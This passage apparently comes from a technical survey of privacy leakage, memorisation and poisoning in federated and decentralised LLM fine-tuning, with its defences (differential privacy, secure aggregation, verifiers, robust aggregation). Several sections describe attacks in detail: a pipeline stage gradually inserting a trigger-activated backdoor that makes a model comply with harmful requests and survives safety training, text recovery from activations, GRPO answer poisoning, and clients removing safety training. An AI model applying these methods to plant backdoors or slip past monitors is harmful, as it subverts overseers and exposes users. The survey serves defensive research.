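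Fine-tuning data is more exposed than pre-training data, which *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) attributes to smaller datasets and repeated passes over them. *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (2026) explains that some older attacks struggle in federated runs because they either train imitation models, which takes a lot of compute at this size, or rely on gradients, and LoRA clients send few gradients. An attacker who only compares two models' outputs faces neither obstacle.

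### What other clients have extracted

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?*, trained Llama models on emails from the energy company Enron. Four clients took part for 60 rounds and used each example only once. One client tried to extract the others' emails by giving the model the first 80% of each. In the first ten rounds, the models completed 0.1% to 0.4% of emails almost perfectly. In the last ten rounds, the smallest model, with 1 billion weights, completed 1.0% and the largest 2.0%.

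Some of these completions contained personal information. Guo and colleagues checked the best-reconstructed 30% of samples from the model with 8 billion weights. After 60 rounds, the model correctly filled in 44 of 118 items such as names and phone numbers, compared with 14 of 84 after three rounds. The rate over all samples would probably be lower. The base models may have already seen some of the Enron emails, which have long been public, but the rise over the rounds suggests that federated training added to the leakage.

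A client that keeps the shared model from each round can extract more. If $\pi_T(v)$ is the probability of next token $v$ after round $T$, the attacker samples from the likeliest tokens with weights proportional to

$$\pi_T(v)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\pi_T(v)-\pi_{T-1}(v)}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the attack favours tokens that have just become more likely. For the 8-billion-weight model, this increased leakage by 13.4% according to the paper's results section and 21.4% according to its introduction. Someone who receives only the finished model can't use this method.

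*Simple Yet Effective* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher rates. Five clients trained LoRA adapters on Chinese legal documents for ten rounds, using models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacking client prompted the shared model with phrases that came just before names, addresses and birthdays in its own documents. With 71,006 prompts and 15 attempts at each, it recovered 20% to 31% of 8,870 personal items that the victim held and the attacker did not. With 3 million prompts, it recovered up to 56.6%.

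Most of these items probably did not leak from the federated run. When Hu and colleagues attacked the untuned base models in the same way, they recovered many of the same items. For Baichuan2-7B, the attack recovered 2,161 items from both models, 407 only from the tuned model and 405 only from the base model, so training added almost nothing to the total. Replacing the labelled personal data with asterisks before training only lowered the share recovered from Qwen1-8B from 22.9% to 22.7%.

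Hu and colleagues suggest that the base models had already seen the documents, and that their own labels missed some personal data. Guessing is another possible explanation, since a million attempts will produce many common names and dates. They also tested two models that had not been pre-trained on Chinese legal documents, and recovered 23% and 26% after one round. These results make earlier exposure less likely but don't rule out guessing, because the paper gives no figures for those models before training. An operator who repeats this test should run the same prompts on the base model and compare the totals.

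### Does federated training reduce memorisation?

Udsa, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models*, compared federated and centralised training of Qwen2.5-3B. Three clients trained for three rounds. The researchers prompted the model with 30-token prefixes from the clients' records and ran a plagiarism detector on the output. The table gives the percentage of prompts whose output matched training text. The first two columns are averages over clients or pairs of clients, so they don't add up to the third.

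| Task | Same client's text | Another client's text | Any text, federated | Any text, centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Dialogue | 1.53 | 1.45 | 3.99 | 3.42 |
| Question answering | 1.45 | 0.81 | 2.92 | 2.15 |
| Classification | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Federated training lowered the measured memorisation rate for summaries and raised it for dialogue and question answering. The zero rates for classification are weak evidence that nothing was memorised, because the answers were too short for the detector. The detector also counts paraphrases and similar ideas as matches. In the dialogue task, the model's responses to one client's prompts matched another client's text almost as often as the first client's own, so some matches may be stock phrases rather than text memorised from a particular record.

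Bossy and colleagues inserted real patient records into three medical question sets, one for each client, and copied some of them ten times. They trained four models with 1 to 7 billion weights for five rounds. The models usually memorised less under federated training than under centralised training, but fully trained Llama 2 7B memorised slightly more under federated training.

Averaging may explain part of the difference between the two studies. If only one of three equally weighted clients holds a record, that record influences only a third of the average. Text that resembles all the clients' data is not diluted in this way. Neither study tests this explanation. An operator shouldn't rely on federated training alone to prevent memorisation.

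### Training choices that reduce memorisation

Repeated text is the easiest to extract. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) finds that extraction rises sharply once a text appears often enough, but the threshold differs between models and even between training runs. Removing duplicates therefore helps, but no fixed number of copies is safe. In a federated run, different clients may also unknowingly hold the same record, for instance when a patient moves between hospitals.

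Adapter rank matters too. Bossy and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B centrally at several ranks and measured how many passages it reproduced exactly.

| LoRA rank | Records included once (%) | Records included ten times (%) | Medical accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 50.9 |
| 16 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 51.2 |
| 64 | 0.31 | 21.05 | 51.1 |
| 256 | 0.57 | 48.95 | 54.2 |
| 1,024 | 0.63 | 49.81 | 53.0 |

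Raising the LoRA rank from 16 to 64 increased memorisation of repeated records from almost nothing to a fifth, with no gain in accuracy. In the federated runs, LoRA at rank 16 reduced memorisation by up to a factor of ten compared with full training, at similar accuracy. The reduction was smaller for Mistral 7B.

Stopping training early also helps limit memorisation. *TRAP* (2026) finds that memorisation keeps rising after the model reaches its best score on held-out data, and levels off only after about ten times as many passes. In Bossy and colleagues' federated runs, memorisation rose with every round.

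Two other changes reduced memorisation in centralised tests with LoRA. Goldfish loss leaves some tokens out of the training loss, so the model is never trained to predict every token in a passage. Leaving out about one token in three cut near-copies of repeated records from 29% to 4%, while accuracy stayed at about 55%. In a separate test, clipping gradients to a maximum norm of 0.0001 instead of 1 cut near-copies from 42% to 9% and slightly raised accuracy. None of these measures guarantees protection for a particular record.

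### Secure aggregation

In one common design for secure aggregation, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it from its own, so the masks cancel when the server adds up the updates.

Suppose three clients want to add the values 2, 5 and 1 for a single weight, using arithmetic that wraps around at 100. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 40, clients 1 and 3 share 83, and clients 2 and 3 share 8. They send

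$$\begin{aligned}
y_1 &= 2 + 40 + 83 \equiv 25,\\
y_2 &= 5 - 40 + 8 \equiv 73,\\
y_3 &= 1 - 83 - 8 \equiv 10.
\end{aligned}$$

The server adds 25, 73 and 10 to get 108, which wraps around to 8, the sum of the true values. On its own, each masked number could correspond to any true value. For FedAvg, each client first multiplies its update by its number of examples, and the server divides the sum by the total number of examples. If a client drops out midway, its masks no longer cancel, so practical protocols include a way to recover them.

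The sum can still reveal a lot in a small group. Any two of these three clients can collude to learn the third's value by subtracting their own from the sum. With ten hospitals, nine would have to collude to do the same. The server also can't screen individual updates, because it sees only their sum.

Secure aggregation adds little time to adapter training. Bossy and colleagues used encryption instead of masks to combine three adapters of 24.8 million weights each in 11.3 seconds, far less time than local training took. But secure aggregation does not change what the model learns, so if the averaged model has memorised a patient's record, users can extract it just as easily as they could without this protection.

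### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record or client can affect the trained model. A training procedure $M$ satisfies it with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ if

$$\Pr[M(D)\in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in O] + \delta$$

for every set of results $O$ and any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one unit. The unit can be a record or a client's entire dataset.

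The definition limits membership inference. If an attacker starts with even odds that a record was in the data and $\delta$ is negligible, its confidence can't exceed $e^\varepsilon/(1+e^\varepsilon)$, which is 73% at $\varepsilon=1$ and 95% at $\varepsilon=3$. At $\varepsilon=25$, the limit is so close to 100% that the guarantee offers almost no protection against this attack.

To protect whole clients, the server shortens any update longer than a limit $C$ and adds random noise $z$ to the sum. With $q$ equally weighted clients,

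$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{q}\left(\sum_{i\in S} u_i \min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\|u_i\|}\right) + z\right), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2I).$$

The noise in the average has a typical length of $\sigma C\sqrt{P}/q$, where $P$ is the number of trainable weights. The average update itself is never longer than $C$. For a single adapter with 65,536 weights and $\sigma=1$, the noise length is about $0.04C$ with 6,500 phones but $25.6C$ with ten hospitals. Noise partly cancels over many rounds, but little of it cancels in a short run among ten hospitals. Client-level protection is therefore much more practical for phones than for hospitals.

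Hospitals can instead protect individual records by clipping each training example's gradient and adding noise during local training, so they don't have to trust the server to do it. This can hide whether any one record was in the training data, but not patterns across many records, such as a hospital's high number of cases of a rare disease.

Protecting a record is also weaker than protecting a patient. The medical collection that Bossy and colleagues used has 1,304 records from 296 patients, an average of 4.4 per patient. When $k$ records change together, the guarantee weakens from $\varepsilon$ to $k\varepsilon$, so an $\varepsilon$ of 2 per record becomes about 9 for the average patient. Treating all of a patient's records as one unit avoids this weakening but requires more noise for the same $\varepsilon$.

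The guarantee also weakens with each round. *Beyond Parameter Aggregation* (2026) proves, for a related design, that a client's values of $\varepsilon$ add up across rounds. Ten rounds at 0.5 each give a total of 5, although more precise accounting can often yield a smaller total.

### What the noise costs

LoRA can amplify noise. If $Z_B$ and $Z_A$ are the noise added to the two matrices, the model applies

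$$(B+Z_B)(A+Z_A) = BA + BZ_A + Z_BA + Z_BZ_A.$$

Freezing $A$ leaves only $BA + Z_BA$, but according to *Differentially Private Federated Low Rank Adaptation Beyond Fixed-Matrix* (2025), the model then can't learn enough. The paper's own method scored up to 11.5% higher than other private methods on a general-knowledge test with a 7-billion-weight model. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) compares private methods on the much smaller RoBERTa-Base at $\varepsilon$ values of 1, 2 and 3, where the differences between methods shrank as the privacy requirement loosened. These comparisons help an operator choose a private method, but they don't show how much privacy protection reduces accuracy.

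Bossy and colleagues cite two earlier studies of federated LoRA with differential privacy that found a noticeable loss of performance even at high values of $\varepsilon$. They also trained Llama 3.2 3B centrally with LoRA and then added noise to the finished adapter. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 cut near-copies of repeated records from 30% to 1%, but it lowered medical accuracy from 55.3% to 51.1% and gives no formal privacy guarantee. The loss may be larger or smaller on other tasks, so an operator should measure it on its own task before choosing a value of $\varepsilon$.

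Noise can reduce extraction even when the formal guarantee is weak. Guo and colleagues trained models with 3 and 8 billion weights, adding noise with $\sigma$ between 0.01 and 0.8. Leakage fell substantially, but the models fitted their training data less well. They learned better at $\sigma=0.01$ than at 0.2, but also leaked more.

Operators can combine noise with secure aggregation by having each of $q$ clients add noise with variance $\sigma^2C^2/q$ to its clipped update before masking it. The sum then contains noise with variance $\sigma^2C^2$, as in the formula above. This prevents the server from omitting the noise, although clients still could.

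### Encrypting part of an adapter

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Because this is slow, *SHE-LoRA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) encrypts only some columns of each client's $A$ matrix. Each column multiplies one number in every token vector. Clients rank the columns by the size of their weights and inputs, and the server uses disguised versions of these rankings to choose a common set to encrypt. Clients move the chosen columns to one end of the matrix and encrypt them. The server combines the clients' encrypted columns separately from their readable ones, and the clients decrypt the result.

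Liu and colleagues tested the method against DAGER, the attack that checks which token vectors fit a gradient. They used OpenLLaMA-3B with rank-256 adapters and encrypted a single column. On short film-review sentences, DAGER's word-recovery score fell from 81 to zero for batches of eight texts, but only from 90 to 66 for batches of four, so the smaller batches still leaked most of their words.

The zero may also overstate the protection. More than 99% of the columns in $A$ and all of $B$ stayed readable, so an attack that ignores the hidden column, or tolerates small errors as TIGER does, might still recover text. The comparison with "differential privacy" in the same test is also misleading, because that baseline adds noise with a standard deviation of only $10^{-7}$.

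In SHE-LoRA, all clients share one decryption key, so any client that gives it to the server exposes everyone's encrypted columns. Encrypting 10% of the OpenLLaMA-3B parameters took 262 seconds over five rounds. Bossy and colleagues report 11 seconds for whole adapters, which suggests that a few hospitals with identical adapters don't need partial encryption. The two timings aren't directly comparable, because SHE-LoRA also averages the products $BA$ and supports clients with different ranks. This makes it better suited to a mixed group of devices.

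### Trusted hardware

Trusted hardware, as in Google's newer keyboard system, keeps the server's operator from seeing what clients upload. The protected program can also clip updates and add noise before it releases the result. Without that noise, the released model can repeat training text just as it would after ordinary federated training. Even if the processor and the program have no flaws, an operator might learn something from the computation's timing or memory access pattern, since looking up a token's embedding reads a part of memory specific to that token.

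### Which protection covers which leak

In this table, "tested" means that a study described above ran an attack against the protection on a language model with at least 1 billion weights.

| Protection | Text in one client's update | Text repeated by the shared model | Whether a record was used, judged from the shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | Hides single updates. Not tested: Bossy and colleagues measured only its speed. | No protection | No protection |
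| Clipping and noise | Tested in part: noise without clipping stopped DAGER and weakened TIGER on a 4-billion-weight model. | Tested by Guo and colleagues at 3 and 8 billion weights: less leakage, but worse learning. | Formal limit if $\varepsilon$ is small. Not tested. |
| SHE-LoRA | Tested at 3 billion weights: stopped DAGER for batches of eight or more, but not four. | No protection | No protection |
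| Trusted hardware | Hides updates from the operator. Not tested. | No protection without noise | No protection without noise |
| Low-rank LoRA | Tested at 3 billion weights: DAGER still recovered text at rank 256. | Tested by Bossy and colleagues at 1 to 7 billion weights: up to ten times less memorisation. | Incomplete: the attacks in *LoRA-Leak* worked on centrally trained models. |

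## Runs that split the model between machines or exchange generated text

In ordinary federated fine-tuning, every client holds a complete model and sends the server changes to its weights. Two other arrangements suit large language models. In pipeline training, each participant holds only some of the layers and passes intermediate results to the next participant, so an attacker can tamper with its own layers or with those results. In shared reinforcement learning, participants train on one another's written answers, which an attacker can poison. Aggregation rules such as Krum compare weight updates, so they do not check the intermediate results or the answers.

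### How a pipeline works

Suppose four participants, called stages, share a model with 16 layers. The first stage runs the text through layers 1 to 4 and sends the resulting vectors, called activations, to the second. The last stage computes the loss, and gradients travel back along the chain so that each stage can update its own layers. If $w_s$ are the weights of stage $s$, it receives activations $h_{s-1}$ and sends on

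$$h_s = f_s(h_{s-1};\, w_s).$$

Splitting a model between machines lets a group train one that no member could fit on a single machine. Larger runs assign several participants to each part of the model. These participants process different text and average their weight changes.

### A backdoor planted from one middle stage

A middle stage never sees the text or the model's answers, so whoever holds it can't plant a backdoor by adding poisoned examples. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026), the attacker instead prepares the backdoor before the run. It downloads the same base model, freezes every layer except the ones it will hold, and trains those layers to comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger word and refuse other harmful requests. The resulting change in their weights, $\Delta$, is the backdoor.

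During the run, the attacker adds a tenth of this change to its layers every 25 steps:

$$w_s \leftarrow w_s + 0.1\,\Delta.$$

After ten additions, at step 250, the attacker has inserted the whole backdoor. Ersoy and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, split into four stages and fine-tuned on conversations about finance, with the attacker controlling the second stage. The loss on held-out finance data barely changed, but when harmful requests contained the trigger, the share that the model handled safely fell from 80% to 6%. The model also answered about 20% of harmful requests after fine-tuning without an attacker, so the backdoor accounts for only part of the 94% success rate.

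Safety training after the run did not remove the backdoor, which still worked on more than 60% of harmful requests. When the attacker instead added all of $\Delta$ at the start, the same safety training erased the backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) likewise finds, for centralised training, that later safety training deactivates backdoors from an earlier stage of training without eliminating them.

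The attacker must either know which layers it will hold or prepare a separate $\Delta$ for every possible stage. Ersoy and colleagues tested one small model and no defences, with only one participant per stage. If a stage had several replicas, the attacker would have to scale up its addition, as in model replacement, and a defender could use a robust rule to compare the replicas.

A client in an ordinary run, with no pipeline, can also use this method by preparing a backdoor in advance and adding it in small steps, much as Gradient Assembly Poisoning moves adapters towards a target. The client has more freedom than a middle stage because it can change every layer that the clients train. Ersoy and colleagues leave LoRA to future work, so it is unknown how well this version would survive safety training.

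### Reading text from activations

A participant running one stage of the model can try to recover training text from the activations it receives. *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training* (Dai, Lu and Zhou, 2025) showed an attack that works because fine-tuning changes the early layers so little that the same text produces almost the same activations before and after. The attacker runs public text through the early layers of the public base model and records the activations. It then trains a second model to turn activations back into text, and applies that model to the activations it receives during the run.

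In the experiments, the participant running the third of six stages was curious, meaning it tried to recover private data. That data included invented personal records. The table gives the percentage of items that the attack recovered exactly, ignoring spaces and punctuation.

| Model | Email addresses | Phone numbers | Birthdays | Long random identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 55 | 25 | 100 | 17 |
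| Bloom-7B1 | 62 | 42 | 99 | 4 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 42 | 16 | 95 | 10 |

The paper's introduction gives the 62% figure for GPT2-XL, but its results table gives it for Bloom-7B1. By comparison, prompting the fine-tuned models with the rest of a person's record recovered at most 18% of the email addresses.

The attack got weaker at later stages, where fine-tuning changes the activations more. It also needed an attack model with the target's architecture, and on the two larger models any other architecture made it almost useless. This requirement offers little protection in practice, because whoever runs a stage can usually recognise the architecture from that stage's layers.

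An attacker who inverts gradients has to separate sums over many tokens, but activations arrive as one vector per token. A larger batch therefore doesn't hide the text, and secure aggregation can't help because the next stage of the model needs each vector. Clients in ordinary federated fine-tuning never send activations, so this leak is specific to runs that split the model.

The same leak arises in split learning, where a client keeps some layers and a server runs the others. *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how such a server can use its own copy of the pre-trained model even if the client keeps its fine-tuned weights secret. It also describes BiSR, an earlier attack that combines the activations with the gradients sent back.

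The type of text also affects how much an attacker can recover. In *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026), one inversion attack recovered every token of clinical notes written from templates, but only 65% of the tokens in computer code and 63% in encyclopedia text. An operator should therefore test a split run on text like its own records.

Adding noise to activations protects them poorly. In one set of tests in *LLM-Attack Suite*, the attacker still recovered between 10% and 55% of tokens under strong noise. Multiplying the activations by a fixed random matrix stopped an attacker who didn't know about it, but it also largely prevented the model from learning. *What Does the Server See?* (2026), which studies models in use rather than in training, similarly finds that noise strong enough to protect the text also ruins the output.

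### Checking the signals between stages

A malicious stage can also ruin a run by sending false activations or gradients. The errors spread through every later layer, so an honest stage may appear to be their source. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) places trusted verifiers between the stages to detect false activations and gradients.

Each verifier keeps a moving average of the activations from a stage's replicas. If $\bar h_t$ is their average at step $t$, the verifier computes

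$$m_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,\bar h_t.$$

The verifier measures how far each new signal lies from the previous average in four ways, including the size of the difference and the share of numbers with the opposite sign. By default, it flags a distance that differs from the median of recent honest distances by more than 1.5 times the gap between their quartiles. For example, if the quartiles are 4 and 6 and the median is 5, it flags anything below 2 or above 8. It adjusts this limit during the run to keep false alarms rare.

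When the verifier flags a bad signal, it instructs later verifiers not to flag the stages that received that signal. It bans a participant after five violations, or immediately after an extreme one.

Dolatabadi and colleagues trained a model with 600 million weights on 128 machines, a quarter of them malicious. Without verification, attackers who sent only zeros as activations raised the final loss from 3.82 to 11.76. With verification, the loss was 3.81, and the verifiers banned attackers after about six steps.

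They report F1 scores above 90%. F1 combines the share of flagged machines that are malicious with the share of malicious machines that the verifiers flag. The verifiers scored 100% on many single attacks but only 87% to 90% on mixtures of attacks. On a model with 4 billion weights, they scored 80% and missed almost a third of the attackers. They scored zero on four gradient attacks on the small model, but those attacks raised the loss by less than 0.2.

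These results assume trusted verifiers, honest first and last stages, an honest majority within every other stage and a warm-up of 1,000 steps without attackers. In Ersoy and colleagues' pipeline, the attacker is the only participant at its stage, so there is no honest majority. Backdoors and privacy attacks are outside SENTINEL's scope. A backdoor that hardly changes ordinary activations and grows in small steps would probably go undetected, since the moving average adapts to gradual change. The verifiers also see every activation, so a curious verifier could run the inversion attack.

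A more reliable check is to have a second machine repeat each stage's work. This should expose altered weights as well as false signals, but it halves training speed.

### How a correct answer carries unwanted text

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) scores each answer against others to the same prompt. If a group of $G$ answers earns rewards with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, answer $i$ has the advantage

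$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

In the simplest version, each training step follows the gradient of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{\hat A_i}{|a_i|}\sum_t \log P(a_{i,t}\mid p, a_{i,<t}),$$

where $p$ is the prompt and $|a_i|$ the number of tokens in answer $a_i$. This is the instruction-tuning objective with a weight on each answer. The weight is the same for every token, whether or not the token helped to solve the problem.

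Participants can share this work by exchanging only text. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a run in which outside machines generate answers to maths and coding problems while central servers train the model. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) attack a version in which every participant trains its own copy on everyone's answers. An attacker therefore needs to corrupt only its own answers, and a rule that checks the final result won't detect extra text.

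Suppose four participants each write three answers to one maths problem. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The attacker's three answers are correct but open with an irrelevant phrase. Early in training, only one of the nine honest answers is correct. Four of the twelve rewards are then 1, so the mean is 1/3, the standard deviation is 0.471, and each correct answer has the advantage

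$$\frac{1 - 0.333}{0.471} = 1.41.$$

Each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.71. Training makes every token of the four correct answers more likely, and three of the four contain the phrase. It also makes the openings of the wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for the phrase.

The effect weakens as the honest models improve. In this table, the push towards the phrase equals the advantage of a correct answer times the attacker's share of the group (3/12).

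| Honest answers correct | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Push towards the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 9 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 1 of 9 | 1.41 | −0.71 | 0.35 |
| 5 of 9 | 0.71 | −1.41 | 0.18 |
| 8 of 9 | 0.30 | −3.32 | 0.08 |
| 9 of 9 | 0 | – | 0 |

If only the poisoned answers are correct and they make up a share $x$ of the group, the push toward them is $\sqrt{x(1-x)}$. This is largest at $x = 1/2$, and at $x = 1/5$ it is 80% of the maximum. An attacker who writes a whole group therefore gets the strongest push by filling half of it with nonsense.

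### Four attacks and two defences

Blagoev and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion weights for 100 iterations, with one malicious participant among four. The attacks taught the honest participants' models to insert a phrase, to treat 2 + 2 or 2 × 2 as 5, to load the attacker's code library, or to write needlessly long answers. To teach the false equation, the attacker wrote solutions that contained the error but ended with the right result. To teach long answers, the attacker generated 80 solutions per question and submitted the longest correct one.

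The first defence rejects a received answer if any of its tokens is not among the model's 50 most likely tokens at that point. It works only if all participants have the same model. The second uses a separate language model with 14 billion weights to judge each answer, and sets the reward to zero if the answer fails.

| Attack | No defence | Token check | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted phrase | Almost 100% success within 40 iterations | Stopped | Stopped |
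| False equation | About 90% success | Not stopped | Worked until about iteration 50, then faded |
| Code library | Over 50% success | Stopped | Stopped |
| Long answers | Length more than doubled | Not stopped | Not stopped |

The defences do not fully prevent the false equation attack, although the paper's abstract states that they prevent every attack except the long answers. The false equation passed the token check because "5" is a plausible enough next token, and a run that used the judge but ended before iteration 50 could still produce a poisoned model.

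Long answers pass both defences because they are correct and the model wrote them itself. Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit suited to each task, but a tight limit could also reject honest participants' solutions to hard problems.

The judge also rejected about a quarter of good honest solutions. A larger judge, with 32 billion weights, accepted almost all such solutions but let through 37% of the answers with the inserted phrase, compared with 4% for the smaller one. Nobody has tested these defences against an attacker who writes answers to fool the judge.

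Blagoev and colleagues withheld the correct results from participants in tests of two attacks, but this didn't stop either one. The attacker generated several solutions and assumed that the most common result was correct.

They also conclude that runs are easier to attack when each participant chooses its own prompts and writes the whole group of answers to them. When only a small share of participants were malicious, the false equation attack still worked in such a run, while the inserted phrase attack failed in a run where everyone answered the same prompts. Because these are different attacks, the way the runs assigned prompts and answers may explain only part of the difference.

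A verifier can also check how a participant produced its answer. *TOPLOC* (2025) describes a compact proof built from the model's internal activations. The verifier recomputes the activations and checks that they match the proof within a tolerance. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) uses a similar proof to reject answers from outdated or altered models.

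Such a proof may not be enough by itself, because an attacker could run a handwritten answer through the correct model and obtain matching activations. Repeating the generation exactly, with the same random seed, would expose this. The run would also have to assign the seeds, because an attacker who chose them could still generate 80 answers and submit the longest.

### Reinforcement learning in an ordinary federated run

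If clients run GRPO on their own machines and send only weight updates, nobody else trains on a malicious client's answers. That client can still exploit the flaw in the scoring by training on correct answers that contain unwanted text and uploading the resulting weight update. The server can clip or compare the updates, but it can't apply the token check or the judge to the answers because it never receives them.

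An outsider may be able to plant a backdoor by supplying prompts alone, without answers. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports a backdoor planted in centralised reinforcement learning with about 200 poisoned prompts, regardless of dataset size. An outsider could try the same by getting prompts into an honest client's data, although averaging between clients may change the number needed.

The US weapons laboratories' project also uses reinforcement learning. Poisoned answers could pass directly from one lab to another only if the labs exchanged responses as well as weights. A judge that reads the whole response could penalise irrelevant text that a check of the final result would miss, but the operator would first have to test the judge on poisoned answers.

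## Screening client updates before averaging

A server that sees each client's update can reject suspicious ones or give them less weight before averaging. Robust aggregation rules such as Krum do this by comparing the updates with one another. On large language models, these rules have almost completely stopped attacks from undoing the model's safety training in a few experiments, but have barely reduced the attacks' effect in many others. A classifier trained on known attacks has done better, but a client that controls its own software could probably evade it. Both approaches need access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

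### Too few updates to compare

Ye and colleagues tested six rules against safety removal, with three of the ten clients malicious. The rules were the median, the trimmed mean, Krum, DnC, FoolsGold and Residual. DnC finds the main direction in which the updates vary and removes the updates that stand out along it. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates are suspiciously alike. Residual gives less weight to values that lie far from a line fitted to all the clients' values.

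*Safe-FedLLM* tests a similar set of defenses on two newer models, replacing Krum with Multi-Krum and leaving out the median. It also tests FLAME, which filters updates by direction, clips them and adds noise, and LASA, which filters them layer by layer. The table shows the share of AdvBench responses that MD-Judge rated safe when the honest clients held LMSYS-Chat data and the attackers used generated data.

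| Rule | Llama2-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 66.15 | 75.77 | 96.73 |
| Plain averaging | 11.35 | 12.31 | 31.35 |
| Median | 13.65 | – | – |
| Trimmed mean | 9.62 | 10.58 | 48.85 |
| Krum or Multi-Krum | 16.73 | 15.38 | 60.58 |
| DnC | 12.12 | 14.81 | 63.27 |
| FoolsGold | 12.12 | 12.31 | 23.85 |
| Residual | 10.19 | 10.77 | 30.77 |
| FLAME | – | 14.81 | 69.23 |
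| LASA | – | 13.27 | 50.77 |

The rules barely helped on the two Llama models, where the largest gain in the MD-Judge score was under six points across all eight combinations of model, honest data and malicious data. On Qwen2.5-7B, FLAME recovered more than half of the safety the attack had removed, and DnC and Multi-Krum almost half. *Safe-FedLLM* concludes that traditional defences fail when clients train adapters, which is too strong given its own results for Qwen2.5-7B. Even on that model, however, the best rule left about 30% of responses unsafe.

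Krum is guaranteed to tolerate $f$ attackers only if the server receives more than $2f+2$ updates. This guarantee covers none of these runs, because the server in both studies received only three updates per round. With three malicious clients among ten, the server would have to draw at least nine clients in every round for the guarantee to hold.

With so few updates, the trimmed mean also becomes the median if it drops one value at each end, because only the middle value remains. Yet the two rules scored four points apart on Llama2-7B. Either the trimmed mean dropped nothing or results vary by several points between runs. If results vary that much, most of the differences between rules on the Llama models mean little.

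Ye and colleagues also tried Krum and DnC with 50 and 100 clients, 30% of them malicious. Krum scored 10.77 with 50 clients and 14.04 with 100, compared with 11.35 and 9.42 for plain averaging, and DnC did only slightly better. If all 50 clients had taken part in every round, Krum would have had enough updates to tolerate the 15 attackers. But Ye and colleagues don't report how many clients the server selected each round, so these tests don't show whether Krum fails when it has enough updates.

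### When every client takes part

Li and colleagues had all 15 clients, three of them malicious, take part in every round. That would be enough updates for Krum, but they didn't test it. They tested the median, DnC, the geometric median and ClippedClustering. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. ClippedClustering shortens long updates, splits the updates into two groups by direction and averages the larger group. The table gives the attack success rate on AdvBench after 20 rounds with Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct.

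| Rule | Medical data (%) | Mathematics data (%) | Half the honest clients with each (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 83.5 | 49.5 | 77.5 |
| Median | 84.5 | 40.5 | 80.0 |
| Geometric median | 83.5 | 46.5 | 76.0 |
| DnC | 1.0 | 85.5 | 82.5 |
| ClippedClustering | 0.0 | 3.0 | 81.0 |

With medical data, DnC and ClippedClustering stopped the attack while reducing medical accuracy by less than one point. So comparing updates can expose safety removal when the server has enough of them and the honest clients hold similar data. Neither rule worked when the honest clients held two kinds of data, because their twelve updates no longer formed one group and the rules could not identify which differences were malicious.

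A rule that rejects the wrong clients can increase the malicious share of the average. Suppose it keeps the three malicious clients and the six with mathematics data, and discards the six with medical data. The malicious share then rises from 3/15 to 3/9. Li and colleagues don't report which clients each rule rejected, but DnC's results on mixed data fit this pattern. Medical accuracy fell to 52.0%, below the base model's 56.9%, while mathematics accuracy rose to 83.2%. ClippedClustering raised accuracy in both subjects on the same data, so it must have failed in some other way.

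DnC's failure on mathematics data is harder to explain, because the honest clients did hold similar data. The attack succeeded far more often with DnC than with plain averaging, and the paper's discussion omits this result. An operator therefore can't assume that a rule effective on one subject will work on another, even when all the honest clients hold data on that subject.

The accuracy figures suggest that the attack may damage skills that the run doesn't train. In the medical run, mathematics accuracy fell from 80.0% to 71.1% with plain averaging, which let the attack through, but stayed above 79% with either of the two successful rules. In the mathematics run, medical accuracy fell to 26.2% with plain averaging and only to 53.0% with ClippedClustering. Testing the model on an unrelated subject might therefore reveal the attack, provided that the operator knows how much honest training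 alone lowers the score.

### How a classifier can find what comparison misses

Ye and colleagues compared client updates without labels and saw no clear difference between honest and malicious ones. *Safe-FedLLM* instead trains a linear classifier, called a probe, on labelled examples to tell them apart.

Suppose updates vary randomly, with standard deviation 1, in each of 10,000 directions, and malicious updates are shifted by 10 in just one of them. The squared distance is about 20,000 between two honest updates and about 20,100 between an honest and a malicious one. These squared distances typically vary by about 280, so the extra 100 is hard to distinguish from random variation. But anyone who knows the direction of the shift can measure the updates along it, where the two groups are ten standard deviations apart.

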